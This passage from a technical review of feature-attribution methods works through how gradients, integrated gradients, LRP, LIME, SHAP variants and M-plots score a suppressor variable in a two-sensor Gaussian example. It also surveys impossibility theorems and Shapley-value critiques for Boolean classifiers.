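| 0.8 | 1.408 | 87.1% | 88.2% |

At first, more signal in x2 makes the best model worse. The model still subtracts x2 to remove noise, but this now removes some of the signal as well. When ε = 0.1, a high value of x2 on its own is evidence for z = +1, but the weight of x2 is negative. Someone who reads the sign of the weight as the direction of the association would wrongly conclude that x2 is negatively associated with z.

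Under the SAP, x2 may receive a score only when ε differs from zero, although the model barely changes between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that the correct score in such cases is unclear. This is a good reason to begin with ε = 0, where the SAP gives a definite answer.

### Redundant features and confounders

The weight on x2 reaches zero at ε = c·s2/s1, or about 0.632. At this point, x2 equals 0.632 · x1 plus noise that is independent of both x1 and the target. On its own, x2 predicts the target correctly 81.4% of the time, but it adds no information about the target once x1 is known. This design tests for the opposite error from the suppressor design, because a method that follows the weights will overlook an informative feature. The SAP allows this omission.

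Redundant features can also be useful together. With a = (1, 1) and c = 0, both sensors measure the signal, with independent noise. The optimal weights are about (0.530, 0.848), with more weight on the less noisy sensor. Accuracy is 96.4%, almost the same as in the suppressor example, but here the model combines two sources of information instead of removing noise. If the noise correlation is 0.8 instead, the weight on x1 falls almost to zero, although x1 still contains the signal at full strength.

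A test for confounding could use images from two hospitals. One treats mostly patients with a disease and stamps its images, while the other treats mostly healthy patients and doesn't stamp its images. Let x2 be +1 for a stamp and −1 otherwise, and let it match the target in 90% of cases. If x1 is the same as before and its noise is independent of the stamp, the optimal model predicts disease when 2.5 · x1 + 2.2 · x2 is positive, with an accuracy of 93.9%. At a new hospital where the stamp is unrelated to the disease, its accuracy falls to 76.8%, below the 86.8% of a model that uses only x1.

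A confounder can receive a high score under the SAP, so the tester has to use the causal graph to mark the stamp separately in the ground truth.

### What simplicity costs

An example with two features can refute the claim that a method never credits suppressors, but it cannot show how often the method credits them in practice. Haufe and colleagues chose their covariance matrix to obtain the weights (1, 2). The Gaussian example also excludes interactions between features, which are one of the main reasons for using neural networks.

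In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tried to remove suppression before training and found that conclusions from two features may not carry over to more. Whitening transforms the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Clark and colleagues applied five whitening and related techniques to the Gaussian example and rederived the optimal weights. Only partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others cannot predict, reduced the weight on the second feature to zero.

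This follows from the derivation above, because partial regression replaces x1 with x1 − (c·s1/s2) · x2, which is the optimal model. The subtraction still happens, but during preprocessing. Clark and colleagues add that the result will not hold in higher dimensions, where what remains of each feature after partial regression depends on a combination of all the others.

Their experiments on 64-pixel images support this. Partial regression was one of the two least effective techniques, and the three that brought explanations closest to the ground truth had all left weight on the suppressor in the two-feature analysis.

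## Deriving what each attribution method returns

To find the scores that an attribution method returns for the optimal model, the tester inserts the model into the method's definition and simplifies. Wilming and colleagues did this for the Gaussian example. With the same variances as before and c = 0.8, the model is

f(x) = w1 · x1 + w2 · x2, with w1 = 0.703 and w2 = −0.711.

The SAP requires a score of zero for the suppressor x2.

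Local methods also need an input to explain, here x = (0.5, −1). The model's output is 0.703 · 0.5 + 0.711 · 1 = 1.063, so it predicts z = +1. The second sensor's reading of −1 suggests that the shared disturbance has lowered x1 by about 1.012, so x1 would otherwise have been about 1.5. The suppressor matters a great deal for this prediction, because including it raises the probability that z = +1 from 78% with x1 alone to above 99.99%.

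### Gradient and integrated gradients

A gradient method returns the weights (0.703, −0.711) for every input. The suppressor's score would be zero only if c = 0. Taking the gradient of the predicted probability instead of f multiplies both scores by the same positive number, so their ratio stays the same.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline b, a reference input that the user chooses. The method moves in a straight line from b to x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered in each feature:

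IG_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + t · (x − b)) dt.

The derivative of a linear model is w_j at every point of the line, so the integral equals w_j and

IG_j = w_j · (x_j − b_j).

With the average input (0, 0) as the baseline, x1 gets 0.703 · 0.5 = 0.351 and x2 gets −0.711 · (−1) = 0.711. The scores add up to 1.063, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This equality holds for every model and is called completeness.

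Sundararajan and co-authors based integrated gradients on axioms, one of which conflicts with the SAP here. As Haufe and colleagues describe it, the sensitivity axiom requires a non-zero score for a feature whenever the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and the outputs differ. The baseline (0.5, 0) and the input (0.5, −1) differ only in x2, and their outputs are 0.351 and 1.063. A method that satisfies the axiom must therefore give the suppressor x2 a non-zero score.

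### Relevance propagation, Taylor decomposition and counterfactuals

In the basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit hands its relevance, which is its share of the output, to the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. A linear model has only one such step:

R_j = w_j · x_j / (w1 · x1 + w2 · x2) · f(x) = w_j · x_j.

The fraction cancels because the denominator is f(x). The scores are again 0.351 and 0.711, so the method attributes two thirds of the output to the suppressor.

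Deep Taylor decomposition justifies this kind of redistribution with a Taylor expansion. It needs a root point r, which is an input at which the output is zero. For a linear model, it gives each feature the score w_j · (x_j − r_j). The scores depend on the choice of root point. The origin (0, 0) is a root and gives the same scores as LRP. Another natural choice is the root closest to the input.

That closest root is also the nearest counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that brings it to the decision boundary, beyond which the prediction flips. The boundary is a straight line at right angles to w, so the shortest route to it runs along w. Because w has length 1, subtracting f(x) · w lowers the output by exactly f(x):

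x′ = x − f(x) · w = (0.5 − 0.747, −1 + 0.756) = (−0.247, −0.244).

The model's output at the counterfactual is 0.703 · (−0.247) − 0.711 · (−0.244), which is zero up to rounding. The counterfactual lowers x1 by 0.747 and raises x2 by 0.756, so it changes the suppressor slightly more than the informative feature. Deep Taylor decomposition with the same point as its root gives 0.525 to x1 and 0.538 to x2.

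"Closest" here means closest in straight-line distance, which ignores that the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring a change relative to the noise covariance Σ, so a change counts as smaller the more likely the noise is to produce it. Minimising this distance moves the input along Σw instead of w. Since w points in the direction Σ⁻¹a, Σw points in the direction of the signal pattern a = (1, 0), so only x1 changes and the nearest boundary point becomes (−1.012, −1).

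This point could also serve as the baseline for integrated gradients or the root for deep Taylor decomposition. Both methods would then attribute the full 1.063 to x1 and nothing to x2. They therefore attribute importance to the suppressor because their usual reference points don't account for the correlation between the features. Finding the better reference point requires the covariance, which also converts a linear filter into its pattern.

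### LIME

Tabular LIME divides each feature's range into bins, by default four with a quarter of the training data in each. It then draws new points and, for each feature, uses a yes-or-no variable to record whether a point falls into the same bin as the input being explained. The scores are the coefficients of a linear regression of the model's outputs on these variables, with more weight on points that resemble the input.

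*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the result for a linear model, assuming that the new points are normally distributed, with the same variance in every feature and no correlation between features. As the number of points grows, LIME's score for a feature approaches the model's coefficient for that feature multiplied by a constant. This constant is the weighted average of the feature inside the input's bin minus the weighted average outside it. It depends on the bin and on the bandwidth, which sets how quickly a point's weight falls with its distance from the input.

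They call it good news that the scores are proportional to the gradient, because LIME then finds the features that affect the output and ignores the rest. Under the SAP, the same theorem is a problem because the suppressor has a weight of −0.711, so its score is nonzero unless the constant of proportionality is zero.

In the default software, the weight of a point depends on how many features fall outside the input's bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, also analysed this version and again found that a linear model's scores are proportional to its weights. These scores do not depend on the bandwidth, because all points outside a feature's bin are down-weighted equally for that feature. The constant of proportionality is the feature's average in the input's bin minus its average in the other three bins.

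In the Gaussian example, x2 = −1 lies in the lowest quarter of the data, where x2 averages −0.90, compared with 0.30 over the other three quarters. The score of x2 is therefore −0.711 · (−0.90 − 0.30) = 0.85. Similarly, x1 = 0.5 lies in the third quarter, where x1 averages 0.52, compared with −0.17 over the others, so its score is 0.703 · 0.69 = 0.48. The software draws its points from a truncated normal distribution in each bin instead of from the data, which raises the score of the suppressor, x2, to about 0.92.

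LIME samples each feature separately, so it cannot detect that the suppressor cancels noise in x1. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even a strong correlation in the training data does not appear in the sampled points.

The size of a LIME score is also hard to interpret. For the model 10 · x1 − 10 · x2, whose weights are equal in size, Garreau and von Luxburg obtained scores of about 11.4 and −4.1 with a bandwidth of 1. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. In the version with ordinary distances, a feature disappears when the average inside the bin equals the average outside it.

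A badly chosen bandwidth could thus hide a suppressor by accident, but it could just as well hide an informative feature. If x1 is treated as normal with its variance of 1.8, their formula gives x1 = 0.5 a score of zero at a bandwidth of about 0.43, so a user who picked this bandwidth would see only the suppressor. The suppressor's score is nonzero at every bandwidth because x2 = −1 lies in the outermost bin, where the average is always lower than outside it.

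### Partial dependence, M-plots and FIRM

A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average output changes when one feature is set to a series of values. For each value v, the method sets x_j = v in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the outputs. Both features average zero in the Gaussian example, so the contribution of the other feature disappears:

PD_j(v) = w_j · v.

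The plot for x2 is a straight line with a slope of −0.711. At the input, the values are 0.351 for x1 and 0.711 for x2.

The averaging combines x2 = −1 with values of x1 from all cases, including many in which the disturbance was positive. In the data, x1 averages −1.012 when x2 is −1. An M-plot, short for marginal plot, avoids these unlikely combinations by averaging only over cases in which the feature really has the value v:

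M_j(v) = E[f(x) | x_j = v].

For the suppressor, this requires the average of x1 given x2. The signal z averages zero whatever x2 is, so this average is the earlier estimate of the noise, 1.012 · v. Inserting it gives

M_2(v) = w1 · 1.012 · v + w2 · v = 0,

because the optimal weights satisfy w2 = −1.012 · w1. The M-plot of the suppressor is therefore zero at every value.

The calculation for x1 takes one more step, because x1 contains both signal and noise. Given x1 alone, the log-odds of z = +1 are 2 · x1/s1², so the mean of z is tanh(x1/s1²). For x1 = 0.5, this is tanh(0.625) = 0.555. The expected noise in x1 is 0.5 − 0.555 = −0.055, and the expected value of x2 is c · s2/s1 = 0.632 times that, or −0.035. The M-plot value is 0.703 · 0.5 + 0.711 · 0.035 = 0.376.

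FIRM, the feature importance ranking measure, summarises an M-plot in one number for the whole model. This number is the standard deviation of M_j(x_j) over the data, so a flat curve scores zero and a curve that rises or falls steeply scores high. In the Gaussian example, FIRM gives x1 about 0.685 and the suppressor exactly zero.

The zero depends on the weights being optimal. If a model instead returns x1 and ignores x2, its output averages −1.012 when x2 is −1, so the M-plot gives x2 a score of −1.012. This is a false positive by both the data-based and the model-based standard, because x2 is independent of the target and does not enter the model.

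A network close to the optimum produces the same error, but smaller. With the weights (0.75, −0.66), the M-plot value of the suppressor at x2 = −1 is about −0.10. M-plots and FIRM pass the test on the optimal model but may fail it on a trained one.

### Shapley values and the value function

A feature's Shapley value depends on what the feature adds when it joins the others. The value function v(S) states how much a set of features S is worth. With two features there are two possible orders of joining, and the score of x2 is the average of what it adds in each:

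φ2 = ½ · [v(2) − v(none)] + ½ · [v(1, 2) − v(1)].

Game theory provides this formula, but the user chooses the value function, and the suppressor's score depends on that choice. The table shows four choices for the Gaussian example, all with v(none) = 0. The first two explain the output for the input (0.5, −1), and the other two explain how well the features predict the target overall.

| Value function | v(1) | v(2) | v(1, 2) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
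|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, marginal | 0.351 | 0.711 | 1.063 | 0.351 | 0.711 |
| Output, conditional | 0.376 | 0 | 1.063 | 0.719 | 0.343 |
| R², model refitted for each set | 0.556 | 0 | 0.776 | 0.666 | 0.110 |
| Reduction in squared error, fixed model | 0.468 | −0.309 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0 |

Marginal SHAP is the interventional version of SHAP, so its value for a single feature is the partial dependence at that point. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount whether it enters first or second, so its score is w_j · x_j.

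Conditional SHAP is the observational version, so its value for a single feature is the M-plot value. If x2 joins first, it adds nothing, because M_2 is zero. If x2 joins second, the output rises from 0.376 to 1.063, because x2 reveals that x1 was measured under a strong negative disturbance. The attribution to x2 is the average of 0 and 0.687, which is 0.343. Conditioning removes the error when x2 joins first but leaves it almost unchanged when x2 joins second.

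The general formula for the conditional score is

φ2 = ½ · w2 · (x2 − E[x2 | x1]).

The factor ½ appears because x2 adds nothing in one of the two orders. The term in brackets is zero only if x2 equals its expected value given x1, here −0.035, so the suppressor gets a nonzero score for almost every input. The same halving occurred in the salary example.

More features can make this worse. If nine informative sensors pick up the same disturbance as the suppressor x2, then x2 joins before all of them in only a tenth of the orders. Conditioning guarantees that x2 contributes zero only in those orders. In the rest, at least one noisy sensor is already present when x2 joins, and x2 can help remove the disturbance from it.

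The third row attributes predictive performance instead of model output. It uses R², the share of the target's variance that a linear regression explains. The signal contributes 1 to the variance of x1 and the noise contributes 0.8, so a regression on x1 alone explains 1/1.8 = 0.556. Using both features reduces the noise variance to 0.288, so the regression explains 1/1.288 = 0.776. A regression on x2 alone explains nothing. The Shapley values are ½ · (0.556 + 0.776) = 0.666 for x1 and ½ · (0.776 − 0.556) = 0.110 for x2.

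The formula for this case in the preprint by Wilming and colleagues gives 0.635 and −0.111 instead, because it uses the weights scaled to length 1. Scaling leaves a classifier's decisions unchanged, but R² also depends on the size of the predictions. The least-squares weights for predicting z are (0.776, −0.786), and regressing z on x1 alone gives yet another weight.

The negative value is also doubtful for a more general reason. A refitted regression can always give an extra feature a weight of zero, so adding a feature never lowers its R², and no Shapley value computed from refitted models can be negative. Both calculations give the suppressor a nonzero score.

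Haufe and colleagues note that whether Shapley values credit suppressors may depend on the value function, and the last row gives a case in which they do not. Here the model keeps its least-squares weights, the average replaces any missing feature, and v(S) is the resulting reduction in mean squared error. With x2 alone, the model outputs −0.786 · x2, which is pure noise with a variance of 0.309 and raises the error by that amount. When x1 is present, adding x2 removes noise and lowers the error by 0.309, so the two contributions cancel and the Shapley value of x2 is zero.

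The cancellation holds for any linear model with least-squares weights. With this value function, the Shapley value of a feature equals its weight times its covariance with the target, so every feature that is uncorrelated with the target gets zero. If the suppressor x2 carries a little signal (ε = 0.1), it has a positive covariance with the target and a negative weight, so its score is negative even though it helps the model. The derivation relies on squared error and a linear model, so features uncorrelated with the target may get nonzero scores in a network with interactions.

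### Checking the formulas with numbers

Derivations like these are short but easy to get wrong. The same preprint contains two more errors, both visible at the input (0.5, −1).

The first error is in the formula for integrated gradients, which is quadratic in the input. With a baseline of zero, it gives 0.088 to x1 and −0.356 to x2. These scores add up to −0.268, but completeness requires 1.063. Each score equals w_j · x_j²/2, which suggests that someone integrated the term w_j · x_j instead of its derivative w_j.

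The second error is in the formula for the nearest counterfactual. A counterfactual on the decision boundary must have an output of zero, but the preprint's formula gives the point (0.747, −0.256), where the output is 0.707 and the prediction is still z = +1. The correct formula subtracts the component of the input perpendicular to the boundary, which leaves the component along the boundary as the nearest boundary point. The preprint's formula subtracts the component along the boundary instead, and it also contains a sign error.

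The conclusion about suppressors still holds after both corrections. The corrected integrated gradient of x2 is zero only if x2 equals its baseline value or c = 0. The corrected counterfactual changes x2 by −w2 · f(x), which is nonzero for every input off the boundary unless c = 0. However, a tester who programmed the printed formulas and checked real software against them would wrongly conclude that the software was faulty.

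Completeness and the zero output at the boundary are useful checks because they follow from the definitions and do not require repeating the derivation. The control case c = 0 is not enough by itself, because the suppressor's weight is then zero and the quadratic formula correctly gives it a score of zero, which hides the error.

Conditional averages need a simulation. The tester can draw a million cases, keep the roughly 25,000 in which x1 lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and average the model's output over them. In about 95% of runs, the result should be within 0.006 of the M-plot value of 0.376, close enough to distinguish that value from the partial dependence of 0.351. For cases with x2 between −1.05 and −0.95, the average should be within about 0.011 of zero.

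Running existing software on a model with the fixed weights can also check the derivation, provided that the software's settings match those in the derivation. The baseline of integrated gradients, LIME's bins and SHAP's treatment of missing features all affect the scores, so a disagreement may mean that the software and the formula correspond to different versions of the method.

It also helps to try more than one input, since the suppressor is unusually influential at (0.5, −1). Averaged over the data, the absolute marginal SHAP scores are about 0.79 for x1 and 0.40 for x2, so the informative feature ranks first, but the suppressor still receives about a third of the total.

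### Which methods give the suppressor zero

The table lists the scores for the optimal model. The gradient, FIRM and the last two Shapley values do not depend on the input, and the other rows are for the input (0.5, −1). Haufe and colleagues also list permutation importance and pixel flipping, a removal test for images, among the methods that assign importance to suppressors.

| Method | x1 | x2 (suppressor) | Suppressor gets zero? |
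|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.703 | −0.711 | No |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.351 | 0.711 | No |
| LRP | 0.351 | 0.711 | No |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, nearest root | 0.525 | 0.538 | No |
| Nearest counterfactual (change in feature) | −0.747 | 0.756 | No |
| LIME, default bins | about 0.5 | about 0.9 | No |
| Partial dependence | 0.351 | 0.711 | No |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.351 | 0.711 | No |
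| Conditional SHAP | 0.719 | 0.343 | No |
| Shapley value of R², refitted | 0.666 | 0.110 | No |
| Shapley value of squared error, fixed model | 0.776 | 0 | Yes, for least-squares weights |
| M-plot | 0.376 | 0 | Yes, for optimal weights |
| FIRM | 0.685 | 0 | Yes, for optimal weights |

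## Proving results for whole classes of models and methods

The Gaussian example does not show whether a method fails on one model in a thousand or on almost all of them. To learn more, researchers fix some of the three objects (data, model and method) and prove a result for every member of a class of the others.

The Gaussian example covers a small class of models, because a gradient method gives the suppressor x2 a nonzero attribution at every noise correlation c except c = 0. Other theorems cover far larger classes, but some prove only that a class contains a model on which a method fails, which is much weaker than proving that the method fails on most models in the class.

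### Complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, vary both the model and the method. The data matter only as the baseline, which is the set of reference inputs that the method uses. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
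- Linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, f(x) = g1(x1) + … + gd(xd), each feature gets the score that the method would give it for its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does marginal SHAP. For a model that is such a sum, they determine the scores completely:

φ_j = g_j(x_j) − average of g_j over the baseline.

The score therefore depends only on the values of g_j at the input and the baseline, not on its values in between. For example, suppose two models each have one feature. Model A returns the feature itself. Model B returns the same value as model A up to 0.5, then rises to 1.2 at 0.8 and falls with a slope of −1 after that.

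| Feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

At the input 1, integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives both models a score of 1. SHAP with the baseline cases 0 and 0.5 gives both a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. But a small increase in the feature raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of such scores as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly, and has a rule for deciding this from the scores. The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" when this is true, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" when that is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models in the class. If the rule answers "rises" with probability p for a score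 of 0.75, it does so for both models. It is then right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p, so

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin that comes up "rises" with probability p gives a sum of exactly 1 without using the scores. The theorem extends the result to several features and to any model class rich enough to contain such piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and a network with three hidden units can represent model B exactly. The score can take any value while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same. If model B returned 4 instead of 0.5 at the second baseline case, its SHAP score would be 1 − 2 = −1, and its slope at the input could still be −1.

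One objection is that nobody trains model B on purpose. The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not show how often trained networks behave like model B. In the 2022 preprint of their paper, Bilodeau and colleagues mention that researchers have seen interpretability methods fail in many cases, but those cases do not establish a failure rate.

The theorem does not apply to linear models. In the Gaussian example, SHAP gives x2 = −1 a score of 0.711. Anyone who knows that the model is linear and that the baseline average is zero can divide the score by the input and recover the weight of −0.711. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete, and it correctly distinguishes model A from model B for small enough changes. Yet both methods assign the suppressor a nonzero score. The theorem uses a model-based standard and the Gaussian example uses a data-based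 one, so passing one test doesn't imply passing the other.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether their results cover conditional SHAP, which is complete but lacks their form of linearity when features are correlated. In the Gaussian example, conditional SHAP gives x2 a score of 0.343, although it would give x2 a score of 0.711 for the function −0.711 · x2 on its own.

They advise defining the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model directly. For models A and B, a single evaluation at 1.1 is enough. With many features, the user can sample inputs from the region of interest and compare the outputs. However, this approach can only answer questions about the model, so it can't show whether x2 is associated with the target.

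*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, attributes such failures to using the methods to answer questions they were not designed for. This is a reasonable defence of SHAP, because 0.75 is the correct difference between the output and the baseline average for both models. But it does not help a user who wants to know what happens if the feature increases.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves an impossibility result that applies even to very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. For example, the product x1 · x2 is 1 at the input (1, 1), and setting either feature to 0 makes it 0. If each feature's score is supposed to predict the output when only that feature remains, both scores must be 0, but then they cannot add up to the output of 1. Giving the pair a single score avoids this contradiction, and the paper proves a positive result for such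 grouped attributions.

### Backpropagation rules that ignore later layers

The theorem on complete and linear methods relies on specially constructed models. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a failure that also occurs in ordinary image networks. They studied methods that pass relevance back from the output to the input by modified rules instead of the gradient. They fixed the rule, let the network's weights and the input vary widely, and made no assumptions about how the data arise.

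Their main theorem applies to the z⁺ rule, used by deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation BP and a common variant of LRP. Under this rule, each unit distributes its relevance only among the units below that contributed positively to it. Each layer therefore corresponds to a matrix without negative entries, and the final map is the product of these matrices applied to the relevance at the output.

Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows what happens to relevance that starts entirely on one unit.

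| Layers passed | Start on first unit | Start on second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the starting point has little effect on the result. If the two top units represent "cat" and "dog", the explanations of the two classes are almost identical.

Sixt and colleagues prove that if a sequence of non-negative matrices approaches a limit, their product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The theorem excludes limits that have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. In the proof, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, and multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only produce columns inside it. With each layer, the cone narrows toward a single direction. Negative entries can prevent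 this. For example, a matrix with the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees, so two vectors at right angles remain at right angles after any number of layers.

Real networks have a finite number of layers, so convergence has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a later layer with random vectors, passed these back towards the input and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction. They used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. All the modified methods except DeepLIFT and the basic form of LRP reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Even in the small network, the median similarity for the z⁺ variant of LRP was above 0.999999.

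The effect is also visible in the explanations. The researchers compared the map for an image's true class with the map for a random class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The index was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The later layers determine which class the network predicts, so a map that does not depend on them cannot explain why the network predicted a cat instead of a dog.

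An experiment with DeepLIFT supports this account of the cause. DeepLIFT handles positive and negative relevance separately but lets them influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT also converged.

The evidence is weaker for some methods. Guided BackProp and DeConvNet set negative values to zero during the backward pass, which is then no longer a product of matrices, so the theorem does not apply. For PatternAttribution, the argument rests partly on measurements from a single set of patterns. Kindermans and colleagues designed PatternAttribution to follow the signal in the data instead of the weights. A method can thus handle the two-sensor example correctly and still ignore the later layers of a deep network. The basic form of LRP, by contrast, doesn't converge but credits the suppressor in the Gaussian example.

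Sixt and colleagues suggest several reasons why few people had noticed the problem. Without a ground truth, it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation, and the standard image datasets show only one object class per image. They also concede that convergence may be harmless in some applications. Alzheimer's disease, for example, affects the whole brain, and local features in brain scans are predictive, so a map that ignores later layers may still highlight the right tissue. Whether it does depends on the data and cannot be determined from the theorem.

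Some repairs make the maps more sensitive to the class or to the later weights without removing the convergence. Contrastive LRP subtracts the map for the other classes from the map for the predicted class, which makes the result more sensitive to the class. Another variant uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and a converging rule in the earlier ones. In VGG-16, its maps change when the later weights change, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the details within each region stay the same.

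*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that earlier theories describe the odd behaviour of modified backpropagation methods without predicting anything new. It interprets the maps as showing the input information used in the decision, rather than a score for each input, and notes that these methods have helped detect spurious correlations. This interpretation may explain why the maps are sometimes useful, but it also means that they cannot serve as feature attributions, which must score the inputs.

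### Irrelevant features in Boolean classifiers

In another group of results, the method and data are fixed and only the model varies. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, study exact Shapley values for Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are 0 or 1. All combinations of inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and there are no suppressors. Marginal and conditional Shapley values are therefore the same, which removes one common source of disagreement.

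Their standard of correctness comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), contains a function that works like an alarm with three sensors, x1, x2 and x3, and a switch, x4. The alarm sounds if exactly two sensors fire and the switch is on.

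| Sensors that fire | Switch off (x4 = 0) | Switch on (x4 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose all three sensors fire and the switch is on, so the alarm stays silent. The three sensor readings guarantee silence whether the switch is on or off, and no other minimal set of feature values does, so the switch is irrelevant. But its Shapley value is 0.17, while each sensor's is −0.12, so the only irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

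This happens because Shapley values average over what might have happened. If we know that the switch is on and that 0, 1, 2 or 3 particular sensors have fired, the probability of an alarm is 3/8, 1/2, 1/2 or 0. If we don't know whether the switch is on, each probability is half as large. Knowing that it is on therefore adds 3/16, 1/4, 1/4 or 0, which average 0.17.

The opposite error occurs in an even smaller function, which returns x2 if x1 = 1 and x3 if x1 = 0. At (1, 1, 1), x1 and x2 together form a minimal sufficient set, so x1 is relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs classifiers with only two features in which both errors occur at the same input. For example, suppose the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1, 4 at (0, 0) and 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output, yet x1 scores 0 and x2 scores −0.5. If these outputs are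 just numbers for different classes, however, the scores depend on the arbitrary choice of how to number them.

Huang and Marques-Silva go beyond individual examples with a construction that works for any number of features from three upwards. It starts with two different non-constant functions, where the second returns 1 whenever the first does. A new feature selects the first function when it is 0 and the second when it is 1. The input to be explained is one at which both functions return 0 and the new feature is 1. Any set of features that guarantees an output of 0 for the second function also guarantees it for the first, so the new feature is irrelevant. But setting it to 1 never lowers the average output and sometimes raises it, so its Shapley value is positive.

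The recipe proves that the error occurs at every size, but not that it is common. For four features, it guarantees the error in about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions, or 0.4%, and this share shrinks rapidly as features are added. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose, and their exhaustive search of small functions suggested that such errors are not unusual. They disclose that the NeurIPS conference rejected *A Refutation* in 2023.

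Tests of the SHAP software might not reproduce these results, because it approximates Shapley values. On models for six datasets, it ranked all the features in the same order as exact Shapley values in only 113 of 3,200 cases. A tester who finds an irrelevant feature at the top of a SHAP ranking therefore has to work out whether the cause is the definition of Shapley values or the software's approximation of them.

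Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the switch does make an alarm more likely on average. If the target is the alarm, the switch is also an informative feature, and the SAP permits its score. The result counts against Shapley values only if the user wants to know which features guarantee that the alarm stays off in this particular case.

A different value function can also answer that question. Let v(S) be 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the alarm example, each sensor then gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0. In general, a feature gets a nonzero score exactly when it is relevant. However, Huang and Marques-Silva point out that for one class of Boolean circuits, exact Shapley values are easy to compute but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. Scores that always separate relevant from irrelevant features are therefore unlikely to be efficiently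 computable for these circuits, whichever value function is used.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, test whether several types of explanation are informative for different model classes. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that could plausibly be the model. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. For decision trees, SHAP is uninformative, and so are anchors, which are simple rules under which a prediction stays the same.

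The result for gradients is consistent with their success in distinguishing model A from model B. A gradient gives the slope at one input, and a differentiable function with that slope can do almost anything further away. Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative. A simple example shows why such restrictions help. If the slope is 1 at the input and can change by at most 0.5 per unit, the output must keep rising for the next two units.

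*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models and complete, meaning that it decides between every pair of features. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "completeness" for a different property.) The argument needs only two models that predict about equally well but rely on different features. If one relies on x1 and the other on its near-copy x2, a faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it cannot be stable. The paper recommends averaging over an ensemble of models, which can leave the two features tied.

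The proof assistant Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, verified this theorem. It also verified the same paper's formula for the ratio between the scores of two features with correlation ρ in gradient-boosted trees, which is 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3 for ρ = 0.9. The formula still needed an empirical correction, because a proof assistant can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that real software satisfies those assumptions.

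How much attributions vary between equally good models has to be measured. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares tree, linear and neural models in 93,510 pairings. When models had the same training data, attributions within a class agreed perfectly in the main experiment, but 61.9% of comparisons between classes counted as disagreements. Attributions from different neural networks also disagreed in 34.4% of comparisons, which the paper's theorem about interactions between features does not explain. Since these comparisons have no ground-truth explanation, they cannot show which of two conflicting attributions is wrong, or whether both are.

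## Scoring explanations against a known answer

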